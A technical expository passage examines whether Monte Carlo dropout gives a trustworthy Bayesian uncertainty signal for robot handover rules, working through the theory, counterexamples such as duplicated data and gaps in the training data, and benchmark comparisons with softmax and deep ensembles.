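A network can predict a variance along with the average, and Kang and colleagues found that this variance tended to grow as inputs became less familiar. But the variance would also be large at the obstacle, where the drivers merely disagreed, so, like softmax, it doesn't distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity.

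## How Monte Carlo dropout works and whether its spread is Bayesian

Bayesian methods distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity by measuring how much a prediction would change if the network had different weights that fit the training data about as well. At an obstacle with two good routes, networks with these different weights would all give the same even split between the routes, but in an unfamiliar place their predictions would conflict. Gal and Ghahramani argue that running a network repeatedly with dropout approximates this calculation.

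### A distribution over weights

Ordinary training returns one value for each weight. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights W have a probability distribution instead. A designer first chooses a prior p(W), which describes how plausible different weights are before any data come in, for instance a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 for each weight. The likelihood p(y | x, W) is the probability of the output y for the input x if the weights were W. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data D:

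p(W | D) = p(W) · Πₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, W) / p(D)

The product runs over the N training examples. To predict the output y* for a new input x*, one averages over the posterior:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, W) p(W | D) dW

The numerator of the posterior is easy to calculate for any particular W, since it only requires running the network on the training set. The denominator p(D) is hard to calculate because it is the integral of the numerator over every possible combination of weights. This integral has an exact formula for a linear model with Gaussian noise, but not for a neural network, whose output depends on its weights through several layers of nonlinear units. Adding up values on a grid is also impractical, since with ten values per weight, a network of only 100 weights would need 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) names the intractable integral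 as one of two obstacles to using Bayesian neural networks, along with the difficulty of reasoning about which prior to choose.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(W) and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(W) log [q(W) / p(W)] dW

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. When p is the posterior, the unknown p(D) only adds a constant that does not depend on q, so it has no effect on which q is best. Minimizing the divergence is therefore equivalent to minimizing

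−Σₙ ∫ q(W) log p(yₙ | xₙ, W) dW + KL(q ‖ prior)

The sum is small when weights drawn from q fit the data well, and the last term keeps q close to the prior. Both can be estimated without knowing p(D).

### Dropout training as approximate inference

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q made of masked copies of one set of weights. Each layer i has a fixed matrix Mᵢ, and a random mask zᵢ of zeros and ones multiplies its columns:

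Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), where each entry of zᵢ is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise

Here r is the drop rate. Setting a column of weights to 0 has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it, so drawing weights from q is the same as running the network with dropout. The engineer fixes r in advance, and training adjusts only M.

Two approximations turn the variational objective into the ordinary dropout loss. One replaces each integral with a single random draw, which is correct on average. Dropout training already does this, since it draws a new mask for every example. The other replaces the KL term with a penalty on the squared weights. If the prior for each weight has a standard deviation of 1/l, the term is approximately ½(1 − r)l²‖Mᵢ‖² for each layer, plus parts that do not depend on M. Gal and Ghahramani derive this for networks with many hidden units. Dividing everything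 by Nτ then gives

(1/N) Σₙ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + Σᵢ λ‖Mᵢ‖², with λ = (1 − r)l² / (2Nτ)

Here ŷₙ is the network's output under a random mask. For continuous outputs, E is half the squared error and τ is the precision, the inverse of the variance of the noise in the data. For a classifier, E is the logarithmic loss and τ is 1. The formula matches what engineers minimize anyway when they combine dropout with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights whose strength is λ. (The bias terms get a similar penalty.)

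The two objectives are the same, so training with dropout finds the best q in this family, whether or not the engineer intended to do Bayesian inference. Gal (2016) concludes in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that a network already trained with dropout is a Bayesian neural network. The method's main practical appeal is that someone with a trained policy can get an uncertainty score without changing or retraining it.

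The derivation requires dropout before every layer of weights. If only some layers have it, the derivation treats the weights in the others as exactly known. Gal and Ghahramani acknowledge that engineers rarely apply dropout everywhere because ordinary dropout after convolutional layers can hurt performance. They note that image networks usually have it only before the last layer. In a robot policy built this way, the spread includes no uncertainty about the features the earlier layers extract from the camera image. If those layers encode a glass as a cup, every run uses the same wrong features.

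### The mean and variance of repeated runs

After T runs on the same input, the prediction is the average output:

mean ≈ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

For a single continuous output, its variance is

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean²

The last two terms are the variance among the runs, which represents epistemic uncertainty. The inverse precision 1/τ represents noise in the data. Suppose five runs of a driving policy give steering angles of 8, 10, 10, 10 and 12 degrees. The mean is 10 and the variance among the runs is 1.6. If τ is 0.5, the noise adds 2, for a total variance of 3.6.

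With a single value of τ, the noise term adds the same amount to every input's score, so it affects how wide a stated margin of error should be but not which observations trigger a handover. Handover rules can therefore leave it out and use the variance among the runs or its square root.

More runs give a steadier estimate. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw their graphs but got a reasonable estimate of the mean with 10. A handover rule also needs a reliable estimate of the spread. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation estimated from 10 runs is typically off by about a quarter, and from 100 runs by about 7 percent. With few runs, whether an observation near the threshold triggers a call can depend on which masks the computer draws. The runs are independent, so the robot can do them in parallel if its hardware allows it.

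### Entropy and mutual information

A classifier, or a policy that chooses among discrete actions, outputs a set of probabilities on each run. Let pₜₖ be the probability of option k in run t, and let p̄ₖ be its average over the runs. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the averages:

H = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log₂ p̄ₖ

It measures total uncertainty in bits. With two options, it ranges from 0, when one option is certain, to 1, when both are equally likely. To find how much of this comes from disagreement among the runs, one subtracts the average entropy of the individual runs:

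I = H − (1/T) Σₜ (−Σₖ pₜₖ log₂ pₜₖ)

The result is the mutual information between the output and the random weights. It is 0 when all runs give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities indicate high uncertainty.

The following table compares two invented sets of four runs, for a policy that can steer left or right.

| Probability of "left" in each run | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the runs | Mutual information |
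| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both rows have the same average probability and predictive entropy, so neither measure can distinguish them. In the top row, every version of the network gives the two directions equal probability, as it should at an obstacle that drivers pass equally often on either side. In the bottom row, each version puts all the probability on one direction, but the direction varies between versions. This suggests that the data were not enough to determine the answer. A handover rule based on mutual information would call a human only in the bottom row. Less extreme disagreement gives an intermediate value, such as 0.53 when two runs output 0.9 and two output 0.1.

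*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) splits uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts for use in decisions, though with a different kind of Bayesian network. The same calculation works for any collection of runs, but disagreement between dropout runs represents a lack of data only if the randomly masked networks differ in the same way as networks drawn from the posterior would.

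### Duplicating the data

A posterior narrows as evidence accumulates, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the dropout distribution need not. If one copies the whole dataset any number of times and trains again, the best weights stay the same because the loss is an average over the examples. The engineer fixed the drop rate, so the distribution of outputs stays the same too. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", since nobody collects the same data twice, but they think it exposes a clear shortcoming.

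A network with one weight shows what happens. The correct output is y = 2x, and the training inputs are all 1 or −1. The drop rate is 0.5, and the prediction is wxz/0.5, where z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Dividing by 0.5 is the usual correction that keeps the average output at wx despite the dropped runs. When z is 1, the prediction is 2wx and the squared error is 4(1 − w)². When z is 0, the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 4. The average over the two is

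2(1 − w)² + 2

which is lowest at w = 1. After training, each run therefore outputs either 0 or 2x. The mean is x, half the correct value, and the standard deviation is |x|. The number of examples does not appear anywhere in this calculation, so the spread is |x| after ten examples and after ten million.

The error in the mean comes from having only one weight. If the prediction is split across 100 identical units, the mean at x = 1 rises to 1.98 and the spread falls to 0.20. These improvements come from widening the network, and the spread still does not depend on the number of examples.

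A defender of the Bayesian reading can reply that this is not quite the procedure Gal and Ghahramani derived. In their formula the weight decay λ is proportional to 1/N, so someone who doubles the dataset should also halve λ. The lemma keeps the penalty fixed, and the calculation above has no penalty at all. The objection is correct, but following the formula does not help. With l and τ both equal to 1, the penalty for the one-weight network is w²/N, and half the squared error averages (1 − w)² + 1. The best weight becomes

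w = N / (N + 1)

The spread at x = 1 equals w, so it now rises slightly as data accumulate, because the weight decay fades while the mask stays random. Gal and Ghahramani note that although each masked copy is a single point with no variance, the mixture of copies keeps the variance of the random mask. With the same prior and noise, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√(N + 1), which shrinks as N grows.

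| Number of examples | Dropout spread, no weight decay | Dropout spread, weight decay proportional to 1/N | Posterior standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

In the one-weight network, the dropout spread and the posterior standard deviation are both proportional to |x|, so they rank all inputs in the same order, and a handover rule with a suitable threshold would trigger the same calls with either one. This match could fail once the engineer collects more demonstrations. The posterior standard deviation would shrink, and with the old threshold the robot would call less often, as it should. The dropout spread could stay the same and keep producing the same false alarms.

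The ranking also fails when some situations are more common than others. Suppose a driving network has three on-off inputs, for highway, tunnel and snow, each with its own weight and mask. The training set contains a million highway examples, ten tunnel examples and no snow examples. The correct output is 2 for both highway and tunnel. Everything else is as before, including the weight decay from the formula.

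| Situation | Examples | Dropout spread | Posterior standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Tunnel | 10 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two scores rank the situations in opposite orders. Without examples, nothing counteracts the weight decay, so the weight for snow shrinks to 0, and switching off a weight of 0 has no effect. A robot with a threshold of 0.95 would call a human when driving on the familiar highway but drive through its first snow alone. This example is extreme, because in a real network most units respond to many situations and training in one affects the others. But it shows that the mathematics of dropout doesn't guarantee a larger spread where data are scarcer.

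Gal's defense is that, in a deep network, fixed randomness in the weights does not imply fixed randomness in the output, because later layers can stretch or compress the noise that reaches them. With enough layers after the random one, the output can have any distribution, and this can differ from one input to another. Gal and Ghahramani saw something similar when they fitted deep networks to about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Networks with drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different spreads, but these were almost indistinguishable by the end of training, so the weights had apparently adapted to the rate. However, the later layers in Gal's example have no randomness of their own, and he concedes that this is best avoided in practice because it sacrifices the ability to capture model uncertainty. Depth can let the spread vary with the amount of data, but the lemma still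 applies to the trained network because it holds for any architecture.

### An undefined divergence

Another objection concerns the derivation itself. The KL divergence from q to p only makes sense if q gives no probability to anything that has zero probability under p. A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any single value of a weight, such as exactly 2. But masked weights can only take particular values, such as 0 and 2, and q puts all its probability on them. Hron and colleagues point out that the divergence is therefore undefined for every choice of M, so strictly speaking there is nothing to minimize. One of Hron's two coauthors is Ghahramani, who had developed the original theory with Gal.

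Gal and Ghahramani tried to avoid this problem by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. The divergence then exists, but it grows without limit as the width shrinks to zero. They stopped at a width of about 10⁻³³, roughly the smallest difference that a computer with very high numerical precision can represent. At this width, the term that grows is a large constant, so it doesn't affect which M is best. Gal's thesis instead restricts both the prior and q to a finite grid of values, so that every value has some probability under both.

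Hron and colleagues prove that the two repairs give the same result. If one subtracts a suitable constant at each step, the divergence approaches a finite limit as the Gaussians narrow or the grid becomes finer. They call this limit the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients are the same as those Gal and Ghahramani used, so neither the training procedure nor the trained networks change. Their proof also drops the assumption in Gal's thesis that the weights feeding a layer grow in total size as the layer gets wider. Engineers usually scale weights at the start of training to prevent this growth.

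An ordinary KL divergence cannot fall below 0, and it reaches 0 only when q matches the posterior. The quasi-KL divergence has a lower limit that depends on where q places its points, so a low value does not show that q is close to the posterior. Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimizing it gives a sensible approximation, though one of their examples is encouraging. When a Gaussian in many dimensions is approximated by one confined to fewer, the quasi-KL divergence is lowest when the approximation keeps the directions with the most variance, which is a well-known and reasonable answer. But q can rotate and stretch to fit the target in that example, whereas the mask probabilities in dropout are fixed.

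Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, compared the dropout distribution with an exact posterior. They modelled the output as a weighted sum of ten evenly spaced bumps because the posterior then has an exact formula. They drew the ten true weights at random and generated noisy observations from them. Dropout either keeps each weight or sets it to zero, so it can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. None of these was the true model, so dropout gave the true model zero probability. Gaussian approximations to the posterior gave it a positive density, with a log density between about 14 and 16. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was between 0.8 and 4.2 for the Gaussians and infinite for dropout.

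The zero probability is less serious than it sounds, because any method that averages a finite number of networks, including deep ensembles, gives zero probability to all others. A finite set of networks can still have about the right mean and spread. The positions of the 1,024 combinations are a more serious problem. The exact posterior in this test is a single Gaussian peak around the best-fitting weights. The dropout combinations are the fitted weights with various entries replaced by 0, so they are scattered between the fitted weights and the origin. The design of dropout determines this scatter, regardless of which other weights would also fit the data.

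Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest a different interpretation, in which dropout changes the model. Each weight gets a switch that is on or off with a fixed prior probability. Training finds a single best value for each weight, which is not a Bayesian step, and prediction then draws the switches from their prior. This explains the results for duplicated data, because the switches are the only random part of the network and the data never update their probabilities.

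### Learning the drop rate

One response is to learn the drop rate from the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a defect. A network with a fixed rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and if it shrinks them far, it no longer fits the data. *Concrete Dropout* argues that the rate has to fall to zero as the amount of data grows without limit. Engineers had been choosing the rate by training a network at each of several rates and keeping the one that did best on held-out data. This takes a lot of computation for large networks and is impractical for a robot that keeps collecting data.

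Concrete Dropout makes the rate another quantity for training to adjust. To do this, Gal and colleagues restore a part of the KL term that is irrelevant when the rate is fixed. For a layer with K units, it is −K·H(r)/N, where

H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

This is lowest when r is 0.5, so it pushes the rate up. Training error pushes the rate down because dropping units makes predictions worse. The upward push is divided by N, so it weakens as data accumulate. It is stronger for layers with more units.

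Standard training methods adjust a parameter by calculating how the loss changes when the parameter changes slightly, but they can't do this for r when the mask contains only zeros and ones. Gal and colleagues therefore use masks whose values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 but are almost always close to 0 or 1. Each value is a smooth function of r and a random number, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust r along with the weights.

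They tested this on points from the line y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. With 10 training points, the learned dropout rates were close to 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, they fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. The spread shrank as the data increased, and the network's estimate of the noise approached the correct value of 1. Learning the rate removes the most obvious fault because it lets the network respond to the size of the dataset.

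The spread may still be the wrong size. Osband and colleagues comment that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation in the limit, but does not guarantee how quickly it does so or how close it comes to exact inference. For the one-weight network with ten examples and the same prior and noise as before, the objective is lowest at a drop rate of about one in 80 million. The spread at x = 1 is then 0.0002, compared with 0.30 for the exact posterior, so it has gone from too large to far too small. The rate is this low because losing the only weight ruins the prediction, and ten examples are plenty to rule that out. In a layer of 1,024 units, losing one does little harm, which may be why the rates for the straight line were still at least 0.2 after 10,000 points. The learned rate depends on how much dropping a unit harms the predictions, which is different from how well the data determine the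 unit's weights.

All inputs to a layer also share one dropout rate. In the example with highway, tunnel and snow, learning that rate would scale all three spreads together, and a weight of 0 for snow would still give a spread of 0.

### Using the spread without the theory

A score can rank failures above successes without being a posterior. Gal and Ghahramani write in their appendix that the dropout model is not calibrated, since its uncertainty depends on the scale of the data and on design choices such as the type of unit. They suggest comparing each value with those the same model gives for other data. A standard deviation of 5 is alarming if nearly all the others lie between 0.2 and 2, but reassuring if most lie between 10 and 15. A threshold set at a percentile of these values would also adjust when the engineer retrains the policy, which would make the duplicate-data problem less serious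 in practice, though it would not correct a wrong ranking.

In an early test on familiar inputs, Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two purpose-built Bayesian approximations on ten regression datasets, using the average log probability that each method gave to the correct outputs of held-out examples. Dropout had the best score on all ten. On a dataset of Boston house prices, it scored −2.46, while the others scored −2.57 and −2.90. The same network with a drop rate of 0, which removes the spread entirely, scored −2.59. It almost matched the better Bayesian method because Gal and Ghahramani had tuned the precision τ, which sets the noise level, on held-out data. Most of a good score on this measure can therefore come from a well-chosen noise level, which is the same for every input and so cannot help a robot decide when to call a human.

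Gibson (2025), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, compared MC dropout with a method that estimates how predictions would change if some training examples counted more than others. For California house prices, dropout's 95 percent intervals contained the true price 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for the other method. On handwritten digits, the other method did better. Its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.39 with the network's errors, compared with 0.30 for dropout, and this measure is closer to what a handover rule requires. Both networks misclassified more than 15 percent of the digits, a high rate for such an easy dataset, so the numbers may not carry over to more accurate networks. They do show that dropout can be almost perfectly calibrated on one task and mediocre on another, as one would expect of a score whose size does not come from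 a posterior.

Without the Bayesian argument, whether the spread rises in unfamiliar states depends on how the network processes them. For dropout before the last layer only, the common arrangement in image networks, the answer has a simple form. Let hₖ be the activation of unit k and wₖ the weight from that unit to a continuous output. The standard deviation over all possible masks is then exactly

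spread = √(r / (1 − r)) · √(Σₖ wₖ² hₖ²)

With this formula, a robot could calculate the spread from a single run. The formula also shows that the spread measures the overall strength of the features that contribute to the output. An unfamiliar input raises the spread if it activates those features more strongly than familiar inputs do, and lowers it if it activates them less. Kang and colleagues found that features often weaken as inputs become less familiar. In a policy where that happens, dropout before the last layer would make the robot look more certain as its inputs became less like its training data.

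Dropout in earlier layers can behave differently because later layers process the noise. The squared error at a training input, averaged over masks, equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the squared spread. Training therefore reduces the spread at training inputs, and it can do so by adjusting the later layers so that the effects of different masks largely cancel. The loss does not cover other inputs, which is a reason to expect more spread in unfamiliar states that does not rely on Bayes' rule. The size of the effect depends on how far the cancellation carries over to those states.

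## How dropout and softmax compare on unfamiliar inputs

Two small experiments by Gal and Ghahramani supported the third premise, that the spread rises in OOD states. In later tests the spread often rose too, but some networks had the same spread in a gap between training examples as right next to those examples. On images, dropout usually detects unfamiliar inputs only slightly better than softmax.

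### Two early demonstrations

Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa, Hawaii, up to a certain date and plotted their predictions well beyond it. At a distant date, an ordinary network predicted the average of the whole series, which was clearly wrong, without indicating any uncertainty. The mean of repeated dropout runs was also wrong, but in a ReLU network their spread widened with distance from the data. In a network of tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, the spread stayed bounded and was so narrow that the graph shows eight standard deviations on each side instead of two.

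The ReLU network's spread widens partly because of its architecture. Each mask leaves a smaller ReLU network, whose output is a straight line far enough outside the range of the training data. Unless all the lines have the same slope, they move apart in proportion to the distance, whatever the training data were. The same property drives a classifier's softmax output toward 1. In a tanh network, the units saturate, each masked network approaches a constant, and the spread stops growing. The carbon dioxide graph therefore can't show whether the spread responds to missing data or just to large inputs. A better test is a region that has no data but lies between regions that do.

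The other experiment used LeNet, an early convolutional network, trained on handwritten digits with a drop rate of 0.5 before the last layer. Gal and Ghahramani gave it 12 images of the digit 1, each rotated further than the one before, and ran it 100 times on each. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the images it labelled as 5, the softmax outputs of the individual runs spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Gal and Ghahramani conclude that a system should ask a person to label such an image.

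The scatter shows that a single run can look confident when other runs disagree. It doesn't show that dropout would have caught an error that softmax missed, because Gal and Ghahramani don't compare the runs with the ordinary softmax output, which may also have been low for an image halfway between two digits. They also don't discuss how uncertain the network was about the last five images, which it got wrong too.

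### A gap in the data

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, leaving a gap with no inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted a dropout network and two Bayesian models for comparison. One was a Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution directly on curves and has an exact posterior when the noise is Gaussian. The other was a small neural network whose weights they sampled from their posterior distribution, a slow procedure practical only for small problems.

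Both references had narrow 95 percent intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout interval had nearly the same width everywhere. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the noise from a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout interval widened, but its width still barely varied. In some cases it was narrower where there were no data than where there were.

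Retraining the dropout network from different random starts changed its average predictions, but every network had a flat interval. Pooling the runs of several networks restored the widening, because their predictions were mostly similar near the data and diverged elsewhere. The useful signal therefore came from differences between trained networks, and the dropout masks contributed little to it. The pooled interval was even closer to the references when the networks were trained without dropout.

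A test with two inputs had a similar result. The training points surrounded a circular hole containing ripples that were not in the training data. The Gaussian process was more uncertain inside the hole. The dropout network made large errors there, but its spread was no higher than outside. No threshold on that spread would have made a robot call a human inside the hole but not in the familiar area around it.

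### Why the two studies disagree

For the simplest networks, a theorem rules out the widening. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves that with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the variance of the dropout runs is a convex function of the input. This also follows from the formula for dropout before the last layer. With one input x, the variance is

r / (1 − r) · Σₖ wₖ² · max(0, uₖx + vₖ)²

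where uₖ and vₖ are the weight and offset that feed hidden unit k. Each squared term is 0 on one side of a point and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Between any two inputs, a convex function lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at those inputs. The variance in a gap therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at its two edges.

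The spread of a network's outputs across Monte Carlo dropout passes can be much lower on unfamiliar inputs than on the training data. For example, a network with two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), output weights of 1 and a drop rate of 0.5 has a spread of |x|. If the training data lie around −1 and 1, the spread is about 1 at the data and 0 midway between them, so the network appears most certain in the middle of a gap in its training data.

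Dropout has this limit because it switches each unit on or off independently. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) derives the same limit for another method, in which each output weight has its own independent random noise and the earlier weights are fixed. When a Gaussian distribution let the output weights vary together, the uncertainty did rise between two groups of data, even though the earlier weights were still fixed. Correlated weights can offset one another at the training points but not in the gap. Independent noise can't cancel this way, so every unit's contribution adds to the variance.

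The theorem doesn't cover either study, since both used more than one hidden layer. The table compares their designs.

| | Gal and Ghahramani, carbon dioxide | Djupskås and colleagues, one input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden layers | 4 or 5 | 2 |
| Units per layer | 1,024 | 32 |
| Drop rate | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Activation | ReLU or tanh | ReLU |
| Region without data | Far beyond the data | Between the data and just outside |
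| Spread in that region | Grows with ReLU, bounded with tanh | Nearly constant |

The drop rates are similar and both studies include ReLU networks, so neither factor is likely to explain the disagreement. The choice of region probably matters most, since a ReLU network's spread eventually grows far from the data, but nothing comparable makes it grow in a gap within the data. Depth may also matter, because later layers can reshape the noise from earlier ones, and two layers can do this less than five. Width may matter too. In a layer of 32 units, each mask removes about five, so predictions already vary noticeably between runs at the training points, and this may hide a small rise elsewhere. Neither study varied these factors separately, so the explanation is still a guess.

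Toy problems are limited evidence against dropout, as the one-dimensional sketch was against softmax, because a network with one or two inputs has little to filter. The Gaussian process is also a biased benchmark because it assumes that outputs at distant inputs are nearly unrelated, so its interval widens wherever data are missing, even if the prediction there is good. That objection doesn't apply to the two-input test, where the predictions in the hole were bad. Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before rejecting the method fully, but their results do refute the idea that dropout guarantees a larger spread where data are missing.

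### Direct comparisons under shift

In *Known Unknowns*, an early comparison, Oliveira, Tabacof and Valle (2016) tested how well each signal separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They trained classifiers on four classes of an image collection and used four other classes as unfamiliar inputs, repeating this 100 times with varying choices of classes. They then used a simple linear detector to distinguish the two groups based on each network's uncertainty. The detector received the entropy of the softmax output for the ordinary network, and four measures calculated from 100 runs of the network for dropout.

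Dropout had a significantly higher AUROC than softmax on handwritten digits. On the CIFAR-10 photographs its lead was small and not significant, even though the detector had more information about the dropout network. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that the photographs were a poor test because their classes overlap. An animal left out of training may look much like one that was included, and many classes share backgrounds such as sky or lawn. Training the networks to give equal class probabilities for examples from two further classes helped more than switching methods did. This requires someone to collect suitable unfamiliar examples in advance, which Oliveira and colleagues consider unrealistic for many applications.

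Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, testing Bayesian and other methods on classification tasks whose inputs had shifted away from the training data. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this benchmark established that deep ensembles degrade least as the shift becomes more severe, and that dropout generally does worse than ensembles, especially at detecting OOD inputs. It also showed that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a method behaves under shift.

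Results from 2026 mostly agree with this order, but the differences can be small. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained the same 18-layer architecture on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The ordinary network's score was 1 minus its largest softmax output. The dropout network's score was the mutual information over 20 runs, with a drop rate of 0.5 before the last layer. The ensemble's score was the variance of its five networks' probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 test images from three kinds of unfamiliar input.

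| Unfamiliar input | Softmax | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographed house numbers | 0.859 | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| Photographs from 50 other classes | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.878 |
| Random noise | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.893 |
| Average | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.883 |

Dropout scored 0.006 higher than softmax on average, but on noise softmax scored higher than both dropout and the ensemble. Even the small average gain is doubtful. The ordinary network classified 87 percent of the familiar test images correctly, the dropout network 93 percent and the ensemble 95 percent. A network that has learned better features may also be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so the gain may not come from the extra runs. The softmax and dropout figures also come from training each network only once, and a different random start could easily change them by more than 0.006.

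Ray also tried a score that needs only one run of the ordinary network. It measures the distance between an image's final features and those of a near neighbor among the training images. Its average AUROC was 0.897, higher than the five-network ensemble's. The ordinary network's features therefore contained more information about unfamiliarity than its softmax output did, and extracting it didn't require random masks.

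*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) made a better controlled comparison, with five random starts for each method. It also used an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and tested heavily corrupted photographs and unrelated images. Deep ensembles had the best accuracy, calibration and separation of unfamiliar inputs, but dropout still improved on a single network. The ranking of methods is less consistent on tabular data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) shifted three tabular datasets toward extreme values. Deep ensembles did better than dropout on income data, but all the methods predicted about equally well on breast cancer data.

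Robots often use object detectors, which find and label the objects in an image. How much a detector's entropy rose on unfamiliar images depended heavily on its architecture. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) compares dropout with a related method that skips whole blocks of layers at random. The detectors were trained on ordinary photographs, and the hardest test used tattoos of the same kinds of objects. For a detector called Faster R-CNN, a standard measure of detection quality fell by about 76 percent, and average entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. For a newer detector, RT-DETRx, the same measure fell by about 69 percent, but average entropy barely changed. Dropout and the related method gave nearly equal results. A small change in average entropy could still distinguish the tattoos if entropy varied very little among ordinary photographs,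 but an engineer would have to check this for each detector.

The third premise is therefore true as a tendency. In image classifiers, dropout uncertainty usually rises when the inputs become unfamiliar, but so does ordinary softmax uncertainty. Given these comparisons, dropout is worth trying when computing time is available, but it may not detect what softmax misses.

### Disagreement against total uncertainty

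A designer who uses dropout still has to choose what to calculate from the runs. In theory, mutual information is the better choice for a handover rule because it leaves out ambiguity, but a medical study found the opposite. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained networks to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Each network keeps the images it is most certain about and defers the rest to a doctor. They cite Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) on this approach, which is called selective prediction or selective classification.

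Toure and Stephens mainly measured how often the network made the most dangerous kind of error, which is labeling an image as safe when it shows disease in need of treatment. They calculated this error rate among the kept images that showed such disease, for every possible share of deferred images, and took the area under the resulting curve, so a lower value is better. The test set had 7,948 images. The dropout network had a drop rate of 0.3 before its last layer and ran 30 times per image. They also tested a variational Bayesian network, which draws its weights from a learned Gaussian distribution.

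| Score for deferral | MC dropout | Variational Bayesian network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive entropy | 0.249 | 0.604 |
| Largest average probability | 0.268 | 0.639 |
| Mutual information | 0.425 | 0.436 |

With dropout, ranking images by entropy worked far better than ranking them by mutual information. When the network kept 80 percent of the images, it labelled 29 percent of the dangerous cases among them as safe using entropy, and 46 percent using mutual information. With the Bayesian network, mutual information worked better than entropy. Mutual information did about equally well in both networks, so the reversal comes almost entirely from entropy, which did much better in the dropout network. Toure and Stephens suggest that with dropout's cruder approximation of the posterior, the ambiguity that mutual information removes carries a useful signal of its own.

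The test images in this study came from the same three collections as the training images, so it didn't test unfamiliar inputs. Many of the errors were probably confusions between neighboring grades, which are ambiguous however many photographs the network trains on. A score that ignores ambiguity will miss these errors. The entropy was calculated from the average of 30 dropout runs, so the result also doesn't show that one softmax pass is enough.

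Mutual information identified unfamiliar inputs better than the largest softmax output did. Toure and Stephens trained Bayesian networks on pictures of clothing and tested them on Japanese characters, where the AUROC was 0.724 for mutual information and 0.665 for the largest output. With records of adult intensive-care patients as familiar inputs and records of newborns as unfamiliar ones, the AUROCs were 0.802 and 0.688. These networks sampled their weights from a learned distribution instead of using dropout masks. The results show that disagreement between sampled networks can be a better sign of unfamiliarity than the softmax output, provided that the networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

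The best score depends on why the robot fails. Mutual information is probably the better choice if most failures come from unfamiliar scenes. But it subtracts ambiguity, so it may discard the signal that would warn of failures in hard but familiar scenes.

### One solution or several

Deep ensembles have an advantage over dropout because their members differ in more important ways. The training loss of a large network has many separate valleys, which are regions of low loss where the weight settings fit the training data about equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg describe work by Fort and colleagues (2020), who compared the predictions of networks trained from different random starts and found that these networks end up in different valleys, separated by settings with high loss. The masked versions of a dropout network all stay around a single valley, because they share most of their weights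 and training has made them work together.

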